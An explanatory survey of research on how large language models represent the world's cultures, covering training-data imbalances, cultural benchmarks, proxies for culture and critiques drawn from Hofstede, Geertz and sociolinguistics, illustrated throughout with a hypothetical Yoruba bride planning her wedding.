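# Evaluating how large language models represent the world's cultures

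## What does it mean to say that a language model represents a culture?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adjust it to answer requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people worldwide ask them about work, food, illness, manners and family. Many of these questions have no answer that suits everyone. A good condolence letter in Seoul may be a poor one in Lima, and neighbors in either city may disagree about what makes a letter good.

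Researchers have begun to test how models handle cultural differences. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined "culture"; each measured some proxy for it, such as nationality or food. Four harms motivate the work. A model may give worse help to people whose customs and circumstances it handles badly. It may repeat stereotypes, treating a crude generalisation about a group as true of every member. It may add to cultural erasure, which *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani et al., 2025) defines as leaving a culture out or flattening it into a one-dimensional picture. Finally, if very many people use a few similar models to write and plan, their ways of writing and living may grow more alike.

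### Four meanings of "represents"

The claim that a language model represents Yoruba culture well could mean that its answers get the facts right, reflect values common among Yoruba people, mention Yoruba people even when the user doesn't ask about them, or are useful to Yoruba people. A hypothetical example helps distinguish these meanings. Tolu, a Yoruba woman in Ibadan, Nigeria, is about to marry, and she and the people around her ask a chatbot their questions.

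A language model needs knowledge about a culture to answer a foreign guest who asks what *aso ebi* means. *Aso ebi* is the matching cloth that relatives and friends wear to a celebration. A researcher can mark the model's answer right or wrong against a reference.

Tolu then asks whether she should marry a man her parents oppose, which no reference work can settle. Whatever the model advises, it gives some weight to her own choice and some to her family's agreement, and researchers can compare that weighting with what Nigerians tell survey interviewers. Cultural alignment is how closely the two match. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) cites one test item about knowledge, on where in Singapore the Merlion statue stands, and another about values, on whether men make better business executives than women. The paper's own example of a value, that Singaporeans prize punctuality,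 is hard to classify as one or the other, because a model can state it as a fact about Singapore and still give punctuality no weight when it advises a Singaporean.

A user who says nothing about their background might ask for a short story about a wedding. If the bride wears white and the couple exchange rings in a church every time, Yoruba weddings are missing from the model's output, even though it could describe one on request. Representation in this sense depends on how often a culture appears when the user hasn't asked for it, and how it is portrayed.

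Last, Tolu asks for a budget for 400 guests. A useful plan covers both the ceremony between the two families and the religious or civil one, includes the cloth, and asks which relatives are contributing. Advice to halve the guest list may lower the total without helping her. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, a proposal from Google Research, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) split this kind of competence into steps. The model has to detect that the request depends on culture, identify the relevant culture, and answer with accurate and varied knowledge in a suitable tone. They warn that fluent conversation in a local language can create a false sense of competence. For example, a model could reply to Tolu in perfect Yoruba but base the budget on American weddings.

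A model that does well on one of these counts may do badly on the others. It might define *aso ebi* correctly but leave it out of the budget. It might mention Yoruba weddings often but always describe them as the same colourful spectacle, or side with Tolu's parents but be unable to describe the ceremony. Existing tests also cover these counts unevenly. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, and found that most treat culture as facts to recall or as attitudes that a survey can capture. Published scores therefore tell us more about a model's knowledge and values than about whether it would give Tolu a usable budget.

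Two broader terms recur in this literature. Cultural representation is how a model's outputs portray a culture, including how often the culture appears and how accurately. Cultural inclusivity is how far a model accommodates many cultures instead of treating one as the norm.

### How a model acquires its cultural content

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely next time. After trillions of these corrections, the numbers strongly reflect associations that recur in the text and hardly reflect those that occur only a handful of times.

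Much of the training text comes from the web, where English dominates. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages underlies many training sets, acknowledges that its archive overrepresents English, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to help correct this. Some developers have selected training data that is much more heavily English. Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) cites English shares of about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% for Meta's Llama 2 (2023).

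Coverage is also uneven within a single language. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Cohere Labs, used a language model to label the cultural content of 5.6 million items from public datasets. Among Spanish web documents with cultural content and an identifiable location, 32% concerned Spain and 13% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. Some of the most heavily covered places are outside the West. India was the most common location in both the pretraining sample and the main sample of instruction data, perhaps partly because the researchers drew equal pretraining samples from every language except English, and India has many languages.

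The effect of such imbalances on a model's output is hard to trace because few developers publish their training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, were able to trace it for OLMo-7B, a small open model with a searchable training set. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures. For every dish or garment in the completions, they searched the training text for documents that mention it close to the culture's name and in which other cultures' names do not predominate. They counted the item as memorised for that culture if the share of such documents was far higher than for other cultures.

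By this measure, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items came from memorised associations. Cultures that appear often in the training text received more of these specific items, and some rarely mentioned cultures received none. Otherwise, the model produced generic items, such as chicken, rice or a T-shirt, or items from a better-documented culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. The evidence is a correlation in one small model, but it fits the way pretraining works.

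A pretrained model only continues text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two further steps, which *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with example answers. In preference tuning, people or another model compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers have far more control over these steps than over the web, because they decide which requests to include, who writes the examples and who compares the answers.

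Those decisions can result in datasets with little cultural content. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of the items they labelled from CulturaX, a multilingual web collection for pretraining. The figure was 12% for a widely used instruction set, 18% for a preference set and under 1% for a set that teaches step-by-step reasoning. Much of the later material is mathematics and code, which rarely refer to any culture. Part of the drop is probably due to the method. The researchers labelled whole web documents but only the requests in the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a dish. Human annotators also agreed only weakly on what counts as cultural. But 68% of the labelled items had cultural content in the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community of contributors wrote for instruction tuning.

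Human ratings favour some societies partly because of who the raters are. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ratings inevitably reflect the raters' cultural backgrounds. Ryan and colleagues note that the raters for one influential early system were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

Recruiting a more varied group would not be enough, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, raters cannot express that preference. To measure how often this happens, the researchers sampled sets of four answers to everyday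 requests from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any answer that leaned towards traditional or religious values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, so the models could produce such answers but seldom did under ordinary sampling.

Training can also exaggerate imbalances in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in controlled experiments with the opinions of American demographic groups.

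Researchers often describe the societies that models favour as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). The acronym comes from psychology, where Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected in *The weirdest people in the world?* that behavioural scientists drew broad conclusions about human nature from samples in these societies, whose members are often outliers compared with everyone else. According to Cognition and Culture's summary of the paper, these societies supplied up to 80% of study participants but held 12% of the world's population. A model that learns mainly from text and ratings produced in the same places might have the same slant.

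The link to training data is less secure for values than for food and clothing. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers all scored close to WEIRD populations on a values survey. Even AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, did not shift towards Arab values, as it should have if the mix of training text were the whole explanation. The paper attributes the result largely to the test itself, which consisted of ten survey questions in English. The Arabic result is weaker evidence than it seems, because AceGPT-7B was adapted from Llama 2, which was trained overwhelmingly on English text. But it does show that training a model on more text in a language does not necessarily move it towards the values of that language's speakers.

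### Tests, defaults and judges

Researchers test models in two main formats. In a closed-form test, the model picks from given options or gives a short answer with a fixed key, for instance by choosing the meaning of *aso ebi* from a list of four. In a free-form test, the model writes an open-ended response and researchers analyse the text. They might request a wedding story a hundred times and count the countries in which the stories are set. Adilazuarda and colleagues make much the same distinction between "discriminative" and "generative" probing. Closed-form tests are easy to mark and to compare across models, but the researcher supplies the options, whereas Tolu will ask her chatbot for a budget without giving it any to choose from. Only free-form tests can show what a model mentions without being asked about it, but someone has to read and classify thousands of answers.

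Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's answers. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which of two answers leaned further towards a given value. On answers that people had already labelled, it chose correctly 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. The researchers had selected those answers to differ clearly in their values, so ordinary chatbot replies may well be harder to classify. A judge also goes through the same kind of training as the models it scores, so it may share their blind spots.

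Results also depend on whether the prompt names a culture. A model's default is how it answers when the prompt names none. Its steerability is how reliably a prompt can make it answer from a named culture's point of view. Nayeem and Rafiei studied both using the differences between American and British English. They compiled 1,813 matched pairs of words and spellings and counted them in public training data. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 later-stage datasets they examined, and made up 76% of the occurrences in the later-stage datasets. Given a neutral English prompt, models mostly wrote American English. Asking for British English shifted the output towards British forms but did not consistently remove the American default. Spelling is a much smaller part of culture than marriage, but each pair has exactly two forms to count, which makes the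 default unusually easy to trace from the data to the output.

If a model plans a good Yoruba wedding once Tolu says she is Yoruba, it is steerable, at least in her case. But if it assumes a white dress and a wedding cake until she says so, she still has to explain something that a user in Ohio does not. Dev and colleagues recommend that a model given no cultural cues acknowledge the ambiguity and avoid a Western default. Here, it could simply ask Tolu what kind of wedding she has in mind.

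## How do evaluation frameworks define culture?

To test a chatbot on a culture, a researcher has to decide which people share it and which parts of their lives to ask about. A definition of culture would settle both points, but the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed offer at most a broad one, such as "the way of life of a collective group of people". In practice, the test questions define the culture. A dataset that covers only food in Indonesia, for example, defines Indonesian culture as what Indonesians eat. Adilazuarda and colleagues think this is a sensible way to study something that nobody can measure directly, and ask only that researchers state which part of culture their data represents.

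### Proxies for people and for subject matter

A demographic proxy identifies the people, for example by region, language, religion, age or class. A semantic proxy identifies the subject matter, such as food, kinship or values. For semantic proxies, Adilazuarda and colleagues borrowed a list of 21 "semantic domains" from Thompson and colleagues (2020), who studied how culture influences the meanings of words.

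Any test involves both a demographic and a semantic proxy. One typical item asks whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits to which they are not entitled is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. Tolu's dilemma can be put in the same form: "Do people in Nigeria believe that marrying against one's parents' wishes is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between?" Nigeria is the demographic proxy. The semantic proxy is kinship, though another reader might classify the question under emotions and values. A researcher can change the group by replacing Nigeria with Japan, or change the domain by asking about wedding food in Nigeria instead. A country can be a coarse proxy. Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups, so an answer that is right for the country may be wrong for a Yoruba family in Ibadan.

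Of the 90 papers in the survey, which date from 2020 to 2024, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. (It is unclear whether the 17 are also counted in the other two figures.) Most studies built a dataset for one region or language and compared a model's performance on it with its performance on Western culture or in English. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this comparison sociologically problematic, because the West contains as many different groups as anywhere else, but useful for showing that models cover other places badly. A few researchers studied smaller areas. One team limited its questions to the Jakarta region because it doubted that even a single country had a general culture.

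The other demographic categories mostly come from Western debates about diversity, so caste, which matters a great deal in India, rarely appears. Studies of gender, race or religion also tend to test whether models stereotype a group, and seldom cover the group's own way of life.

The papers were spread just as unevenly across subjects, with 25 of the 55 that used a semantic proxy dealing with emotions and values. This is partly because the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, supplies both the questions and each country's answers, whereas a researcher interested in kinship terms has to build a dataset from scratch. Growing interest in AI ethics also drew researchers towards values.

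### From subject matter to social life

A list of domains shows what a test asks about, but culture also affects how people speak and what they bother to speak about. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, distinguish four ways in which culture bears on language, of which Adilazuarda and colleagues kept the last three:

- *Linguistic form and style* is how people put things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative that would sound rude in English.
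- *Common ground* is the knowledge that members of a culture can assume in each other. It includes concepts, such as where a cup ends and a mug begins, and common sense, such as how and why people marry.
- *Aboutness* is which topics people care to talk about.
- *Objectives and values* are what people strive for and consider good.

Beer reviews show the difference between aboutness and values. Researchers have often used them to test whether software can distinguish praise from complaint. In a culture where nobody drinks beer, the reviews cover a topic that doesn't matter to people, which is a failure of aboutness. Where religion forbids alcohol, they may also offend, which is a conflict of values. A model could classify every review correctly and the test would not reveal either problem, because both lie in the choice of topic.

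The question about marrying against one's parents' wishes belongs under objectives and values, and a good answer also draws on common ground about what parental consent involves. The question cannot test aboutness, because the researcher chose the topic, or style, because the model answers by choosing an option.

Hershcovich and colleagues also point out that developers should respect a culture's values, but that some of those values harm some of its members. No classification removes this conflict. Tolu may want a chatbot to honour deference to parents, or she may be trying to resist pressure to defer to them. Hershcovich and colleagues offer no general solution, but they advise researchers to work with members of the culture, who can best judge which of its attitudes to challenge.

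Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, did commit themselves to a working definition. For them, culture consists of a society's collective ideas, shared language and social practices, which emerge from people's interactions and change through them. They divide it into three branches with 11 elements:

| Branch | Elements |
|---|---|
| Ideational | Concepts; knowledge; values; norms and morals; artefacts |
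| Linguistic | Dialects; styles, registers and genres |
| Social | Relationships; context; communicative goals; demographics |

The social branch is the main addition. Adilazuarda and colleagues use age or income to say whose culture a test covers, whereas Liu and colleagues count such characteristics among the elements of culture. They suggest that developers use the whole list of elements as a checklist. The marriage question, for example, would fall under norms and morals, which they illustrate with attitudes to filial obedience, and it involves a relationship between parent and child. But it has no situation and no communicative goal, because nobody in it is asking for anything. Tolu's actual request to a chatbot has both, since she wants advice and might want it before a family meeting or after a quarrel.

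In their review of 127 publications, Liu and colleagues found at least some data for every element. Researchers had made most progress on values, especially social biases, and on knowledge, especially exam-style questions, but data on social elements was scarce. Liu and colleagues also borrowed a distinction from public health between surface adaptation, which uses a group's language and familiar references, and deep adaptation, which takes account of the social and historical forces behind its behaviour. A model that explains *aso ebi* when asked has adapted at the surface, while one that includes the cloth in a wedding budget without a reminder has adapted somewhat more deeply. In 2024 they knew of no work that measured how deeply a model had adapted.

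### Whether a test allows for disagreement

Nigerians do not all agree about marrying against their parents' wishes, and a test can record that disagreement or ignore it. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, a survey from Amazon, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) treat this choice as a separate dimension. They classify tests by cultural group (whom the model should match), cultural elements (in what respect) and awareness scope (whether the test considers only the majority or also minorities within the group). The first two correspond closely to demographic and semantic proxies. They illustrate the third with a hypothetical recipe recommender for Singapore, where a majority-focused version suggests the best-known dishes and a diversity-aware version fully includes Malay, Indian and other minority food traditions.

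In practice they judged awareness scope from how a test computes its score. Suppose that 50% of Nigerians in a survey call such a marriage never justifiable, 30% say something in between and 20% say always justifiable. A majority-focused test gives full marks to a model that always answers "never". A diversity-aware test compares the model's spread of answers with the survey's, often by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The model that always says "never" would score about 0.31, and one that answered in the survey's proportions would score 0.

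Using their scheme, Wu and colleagues classified 102 of 105 text-only test sets as majority-focused. The three exceptions all concern values, probably because opinion surveys already record how answers are distributed. None of the test sets on food, clothing or language included variation within a group in its right answers.

Datasets still defined cultural groups mainly by region and language. Of the 105 datasets, 80 used region and 61 used language, while only 8 used religion and 7 ethnicity. The survey's figures of 37.9% for region and 28.9% for language are lower because they are shares of all the labels assigned, and one dataset can have several. Tests that considered gender, religion or class were disproportionately about stereotypes, much as Adilazuarda and colleagues had found a year earlier.

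These counts are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled every dataset independently, and their agreement was 0.45 for groups and 0.57 for elements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Datasets about Singapore were especially hard to label, because they might define their group by region, language or ethnicity. The labellers settled most disagreements through discussion, and a third researcher decided the rest. The two labellers agreed completely on awareness scope, so the finding about majority-focused tests is the most reliable of the three.

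The scheme can help find gaps in the datasets before a product launch. In a safety exercise that Singapore's media regulator ran with the organisation Humane Intelligence, 362 experts tested four models and recorded 3,222 instances of cultural bias across nine Asian countries. One model associated Singapore's Chinatown and Little India with higher crime. Only six of the 105 datasets dealt with Singapore, and none of these covered gender, class, ethnicity or stereotypes.

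### A scheme with 140 dimensions

*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test directly from a classification of culture. The classification is based on the "cultural iceberg", an image associated with the anthropologist Edward Hall, in which visible customs rest on a larger mass of hidden assumptions. It has three layers: institutional norms such as geography and festivals, patterns of behaviour, and core values and social structures. Experts in cultural studies helped divide these into 5 categories, 18 topics and 140 dimensions. The earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison had 6 to 30 dimensions.

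Software then joined each dimension to the name of a culture to make a search query, such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture". GPT-4o filtered and summarised the resulting web pages, and a language model wrote questions from the summaries. Some questions are about facts and some are about the meaning of a practice. Others contain a misleading cultural assumption or require the model being tested to combine several pieces of knowledge. This produced about 44,100 questions on Spanish and Chinese culture, half in English and half in the local language. Human checkers approved over 97% of the knowledge they sampled and over 99% of the questions, though they checked the questions only for consistency between question, answer and source.

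The models date from 2023 to 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection of them.

| Model | Spanish culture, asked in English | Spanish culture, asked in Spanish | Chinese culture, asked in English | Chinese culture, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.9 | 64.4 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5 | 66.4 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
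| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 73.4 | 79.6 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2 | 65.9 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.1 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 58.6 |
| PolyLM-13B | 45.8 | 20.4 | 22.5 | 33.0 |

Every model did worse on Spanish culture when the questions were in Spanish. Results varied for Chinese culture, and several models from Chinese developers did better when the questions were in Chinese. The language of a question can therefore change a score by 10 or 20 points while the culture stays the same, which is a good reason to treat language and culture separately.

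Zhang and colleagues draw some other conclusions that their data supports less well. They report that larger models generally do better, yet Qwen2.5-32B scored far below a much smaller model from the same family on Chinese questions, which may point to a fault in the run or the marking. They also argue from PolyLM's low scores that extra multilingual training does not bring cultural understanding. But PolyLM is an older model, and such low scores on a test that includes true-or-false questions suggest that it struggled with the task itself. Their finding on step-by-step reasoning rests on a fairer comparison, because they ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. Reasoning added 5.5 points on Chinese culture in Chinese and 2.1 points on Spanish culture in Spanish. They infer that reasoning helps mainly when a model already has the relevant knowledge.

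The main benefit of using so many dimensions is that developers can see where a model is weak, which is easier to act on than an overall score. On Spanish culture, models did well on significant dates but poorly on units of measurement. They answered questions about family dynamics well in English but badly in Spanish.

The scheme is much less precise about people. Zhang and colleagues sometimes refer to "Spanish culture" and sometimes to Spanish-speaking cultures, although the latter include Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain. If they extended the test to Nigeria, the marriage question would go in the deepest layer, under family dynamics. Its reference answer would come from pages that a search engine ranked highly, and the test would be majority-focused in Wu and colleagues' terms. A question in the deepest layer can still have a shallow reference answer, since a web summary may report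 that Nigerian parents expect to be consulted without explaining what the consultation means to them.

### What remained untested, and what has changed

In their 2024 survey of research on large language models, Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of quantity, time, kinship, pronouns and other function words, spatial relations, the body, or aspects of the physical and mental worlds. Such gaps depend partly on which studies a survey includes. Liu and colleagues, whose survey was not limited to large language models, list a 2022 study of how time expressions vary across cultures.

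By 2025 researchers had begun to fill some of the gaps. Wu and colleagues counted 17 datasets on the physical world, 5 on kinship, 2 on the body and 1 on cognition. They found none on quantity, time, function words, spatial relations, sense perception, possession or motion. CultureScope's questions on units of measurement come close to quantity, and models' poor results on them suggest that the neglected domains are worth testing. Function words are worth testing too, because in Hindi, for example, the right pronoun depends on the social relationship between the speakers. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of these rules. The 9 datasets on values in the later survey are not comparable with the 25 papers in the earlier one, so they don't show a decline. Wu and colleagues filed norms under social and political relations, which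 had 59 datasets.

At least one study has now tested aboutness, which Adilazuarda and colleagues called completely unexplored, though the study does not use that term. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what residents of nine countries consider most important in their culture with what three models mention when they describe those countries. It still uses country as a proxy for culture. Work on style and social interaction has also begun. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe a framework that scores the structure of conversations and a model's sensitivity to style.

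Several tests from 2026 name the theories they draw on. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), a benchmark of Danish culture, uses Liu and colleagues' taxonomy and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, which include individualism and attitudes to unequal power. It presents these dimensions as a starting point rather than a complete description of a culture. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) combines the iceberg model with Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks mental tasks from remembering to creating. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) checks each question against four theories of cultural values, including Hofstede's, to see whether any gives a reason to expect judgements to differ between cultures. Naming a theory answers the complaint that researchers leave culture undefined, but theories of values are of little help with cultural differences in time, space or pronouns.

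*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies models' cultural capabilities rather than defining culture itself. Its three levels are cultural awareness, sensitivity and competence. Most existing benchmarks test awareness, and the paper cites the argument that a high score on them shows that a model knows the cultures in the test, without showing that it can cope with an unfamiliar one.

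## Why are these definitions called reductionist, and what would improve on them?

Critics call a definition of culture reductionist when it replaces a way of life with something much simpler, usually a list of facts about a country or the country's scores on a questionnaire. Such a list might include "Yoruba wedding guests wear *aso ebi*," which leaves out the families who do things differently, any change in the custom over generations, and what guests express by wearing the cloth. Critics often also call such definitions essentialist, meaning that they assume a group has a fixed nature that all its members share. On that assumption, knowing that someone is Yoruba is enough to know what she values.

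### Hofstede's dimensions

The best-known attempt to express national cultures in numbers comes from Geert Hofstede, who compared the answers that IBM employees in many countries gave to staff surveys. His model now has six dimensions:

- power distance, or how far people accept unequal power
- individualism against collectivism
- masculinity against femininity, roughly achievement against care
- uncertainty avoidance
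- long-term against short-term orientation
- indulgence against restraint

Hofstede's model scores each country on six dimensions, so it reduces Nigeria to six numbers. The scores are easy to compare, and some researchers now give Hofstede's questionnaire to language models.

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney attacked the model in 2002. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied by restating his answers to five standard criticisms:

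| Criticism | Hofstede's answer |
|---|---|
| Surveys are a poor way to measure culture | They should not be the only way |
| Nations are the wrong units | True, but researchers usually have no others to compare, and nations are better than nothing |
| One company's staff cannot represent a nation | The study measured differences between nations, and IBM's staff were unusually well matched from country to country |
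| The data are old | The differences probably go back centuries, and recent replications show no loss of validity |
| Four or five dimensions are too few | Others may propose more, if these are independent of the existing ones and correlate with outside measures |

Hofstede's best evidence comes from outside IBM. In the early 1970s he put some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a business school in Lausanne. The main differences between countries reappeared, even though everyone answered in English. By 2001 he counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other measures, such as income inequality and spending on foreign aid. These results would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only something peculiar to IBM. But the count of significant correlations means less without the number that researchers tested, and Hofstede concedes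 that different replications confirm different dimensions. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* lists failed replications among the criticisms of the model, along with a probable Western, male and managerial bias in the survey's design.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of applying a pattern found among groups to the individuals in them. Suppose people in two countries rate the importance of independence from their parents on a 100-point scale, with averages of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 20 in each country. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will give a higher rating than a random person from the other about 36% of the time. McSweeney argues in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) that writers on national culture often go further and treat it as determining what people do, leaving no room for other influences or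 for choice.

Hofstede had already rejected that view. He wrote that economic, political or institutional factors often explain behaviour better than culture does. He also regarded his dimensions as constructs, like "forces" in physics, which researchers should drop once they are no longer useful for explaining and predicting. On this reading, the scores may be a fair summary of how countries differ, but they are a bad guide for a chatbot, which is usually answering one person. If a model advised Tolu to obey her parents because Nigeria scores low on individualism, it would commit the ecological fallacy.

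### Thin and thick description

A score also doesn't capture what people's actions mean to them, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought students of culture should look for. In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), he borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of boys rapidly contracting their right eyelids, a movement that would look the same on camera each time. One boy has an involuntary twitch, and another is winking at a friend to signal a conspiracy. A third makes the same movement to mock the winker, and may first practise it alone in front of a mirror.

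A thin description of the boy at the mirror is that he is contracting his eyelid, while a thick one is that he is rehearsing a parody of his friend's wink. The thick description makes sense only to someone who knows that contracting an eyelid on purpose can be a secret signal in this community.

Geertz then gave a real case from his field notes, a story he heard in Morocco in 1968 about events in 1912. Robbers from a Berber tribe raided the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen was entitled to several times the value of the stolen goods. He and an allied sheikh seized the tribe's sheep and negotiated damages of 500 animals. When Cohen drove them home, French soldiers did not believe him, jailed him as a spy for the rebels and took the sheep. A thin description would say only that a man arrived with a flock, leaving out that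 Cohen and the Berbers saw the sheep as lawful compensation and the French saw them as evidence of treason.

Geertz also criticised a school of anthropology whose approach resembled that of today's benchmarks. Its members held that a culture is whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably in it, and tried to write this knowledge as a system of rules. Their critics asked whether such rules captured what people really think or merely produced the same behaviour, and the same question applies to a language model that passes a test of etiquette.

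The distinction applies to *aso ebi*. Two of Tolu's cousins might come to the wedding in ordinary clothes, one because they could not afford the cloth and the other to protest against the match. A multiple-choice question about what guests wear would not capture this difference, but a chatbot helping Tolu write to each cousin would need to account for it.

Thick description has its own problems. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) says that anthropological fieldwork, which takes one to three years in a community, is impractical for AI developers to imitate. She also points out that anthropologists developed many of their concepts in the service of colonial governments, and often imposed their own categories on the people they studied. But she still warns developers against reading values directly from behaviour, using another of Geertz's cases. Men at Balinese cockfights staked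 large sums at even odds on birds that were clearly outmatched. Software that inferred their values from their bets would classify them as bad gamblers, but Geertz found that they were backing their allies and protecting their standing.

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, are more hopeful about scale. They argue that language models can help produce and process far more thick descriptions than human scholars ever could. They also treat thickness as a matter of degree, so a test can be thicker than its predecessors without matching a year of fieldwork. But the quality of a model's descriptions depends on where it gets its context. If it learned about weddings from what strangers write about them online, its descriptions could be long and detailed and still reflect an outsider's view.

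### Culture as something people do

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that research on language models and culture keeps meeting the same problems because it lacks a theory of culture. They collected the limitations that researchers themselves acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024:

| Limitation or concern | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The data covers only a few cultures | 40% |
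| The chosen proxy is too narrow or too coarse | about 37% |
| The proxy misses variation within a group (mentioned specifically) | 28% |
| The data may contain stereotypes presented as knowledge | 14% |
| The data is static, although culture changes | 12% |

These are shares of papers that admit a problem, so they don't show how common each problem is. Almost any fixed set of questions is static, for example, yet only about one paper in eight says so. Zhou and colleagues describe their sample as illustrative.

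Fixing one problem tends to worsen another because researchers have conflicting goals. They want a model to adapt to a user's culture, but also to recognise when adapting would be stereotyping. They also want a test to cover many cultures, each in depth. National surveys are a cheap way to cover many cultures, but depth comes from local informants, who cover only a few places.

For a better theory, Zhou and colleagues turn to sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, whose researchers had faced similar problems. Early sociolinguists sorted speakers by class or gender. Their successors looked for categories that mattered locally but still treated membership as fixed. More recent work studies how people use language, clothes and manner to present themselves as a certain kind of person. Zhou and colleagues take five principles from a synthesis of this work by Mary Bucholtz and Kira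 Hall (2005):

- *Emergence*: people create identities through interaction, so culture is partly a product of conversation.
- *Positionality*: a person has identities at several levels at once. Tolu is a Nigerian, a daughter and, in an argument about the guest list, perhaps the one who is paying.
- *Indexicality*: words, clothes and gestures acquire social meaning by pointing to, or "indexing", kinds of people and attitudes.
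- *Relationality*: identities take their meaning from other identities, including through disputes about who is authentic.
- *Partialness*: every account of a culture is incomplete, because whoever gives it has a particular position.

The linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton recorded an exchange between two Latina students from rival gangs that illustrates several of these. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish because hers isn't good enough. Lupe is using Spanish to assert that she is Mexican. Patricia rejects the claim but confirms that Spanish is what counts. A dataset might record that Mexican Americans value Spanish, which would be true but would miss how the girls use that value against each other.

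Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that current methods are far from capturing this. They suggest studying online threads in which people challenge or enforce a norm, and collecting text together with its setting. A benchmark built this way might include a question about how Patricia's reply affects Lupe's claim, instead of one about which language Mexicans speak.

### Are facts mined from the web only stereotypes?

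Zhou and colleagues also argue from indexicality that collecting statements about cultural groups from social media and the web can capture only stereotypes. Several research teams have built datasets this way, and their entries generally take the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted".

Zhou and colleagues start with the first-order index, a habit that marks membership of a group. People in the American Midwest say "pop" where many other Americans say "soda", so a speaker who says "pop" may well be a Midwesterner. Once Americans notice this and comment that Midwesterners say "pop", the comment becomes a piece of culture in its own right, called a higher-order index. A dataset mined from talk about groups consists of such comments, so it is mainly evidence about the people who wrote them, who may have been posting about culture shock, and only indirectly about the groups they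 describe. They add that everything in the dataset is a stereotype as the linguist William Labov defined the term, a form that people openly discuss.

The last step depends on Labov's technical meaning of "stereotype", in which a form can be a stereotype without being a crude generalisation. For example, "Midwesterners say 'pop'" accurately describes how many of them talk. The argument therefore does not show that mined facts are false, exaggerated or harmful. To find out how many are, someone would have to compare a sample of them with what members of each group actually do, and Zhou and colleagues do not report such a check.

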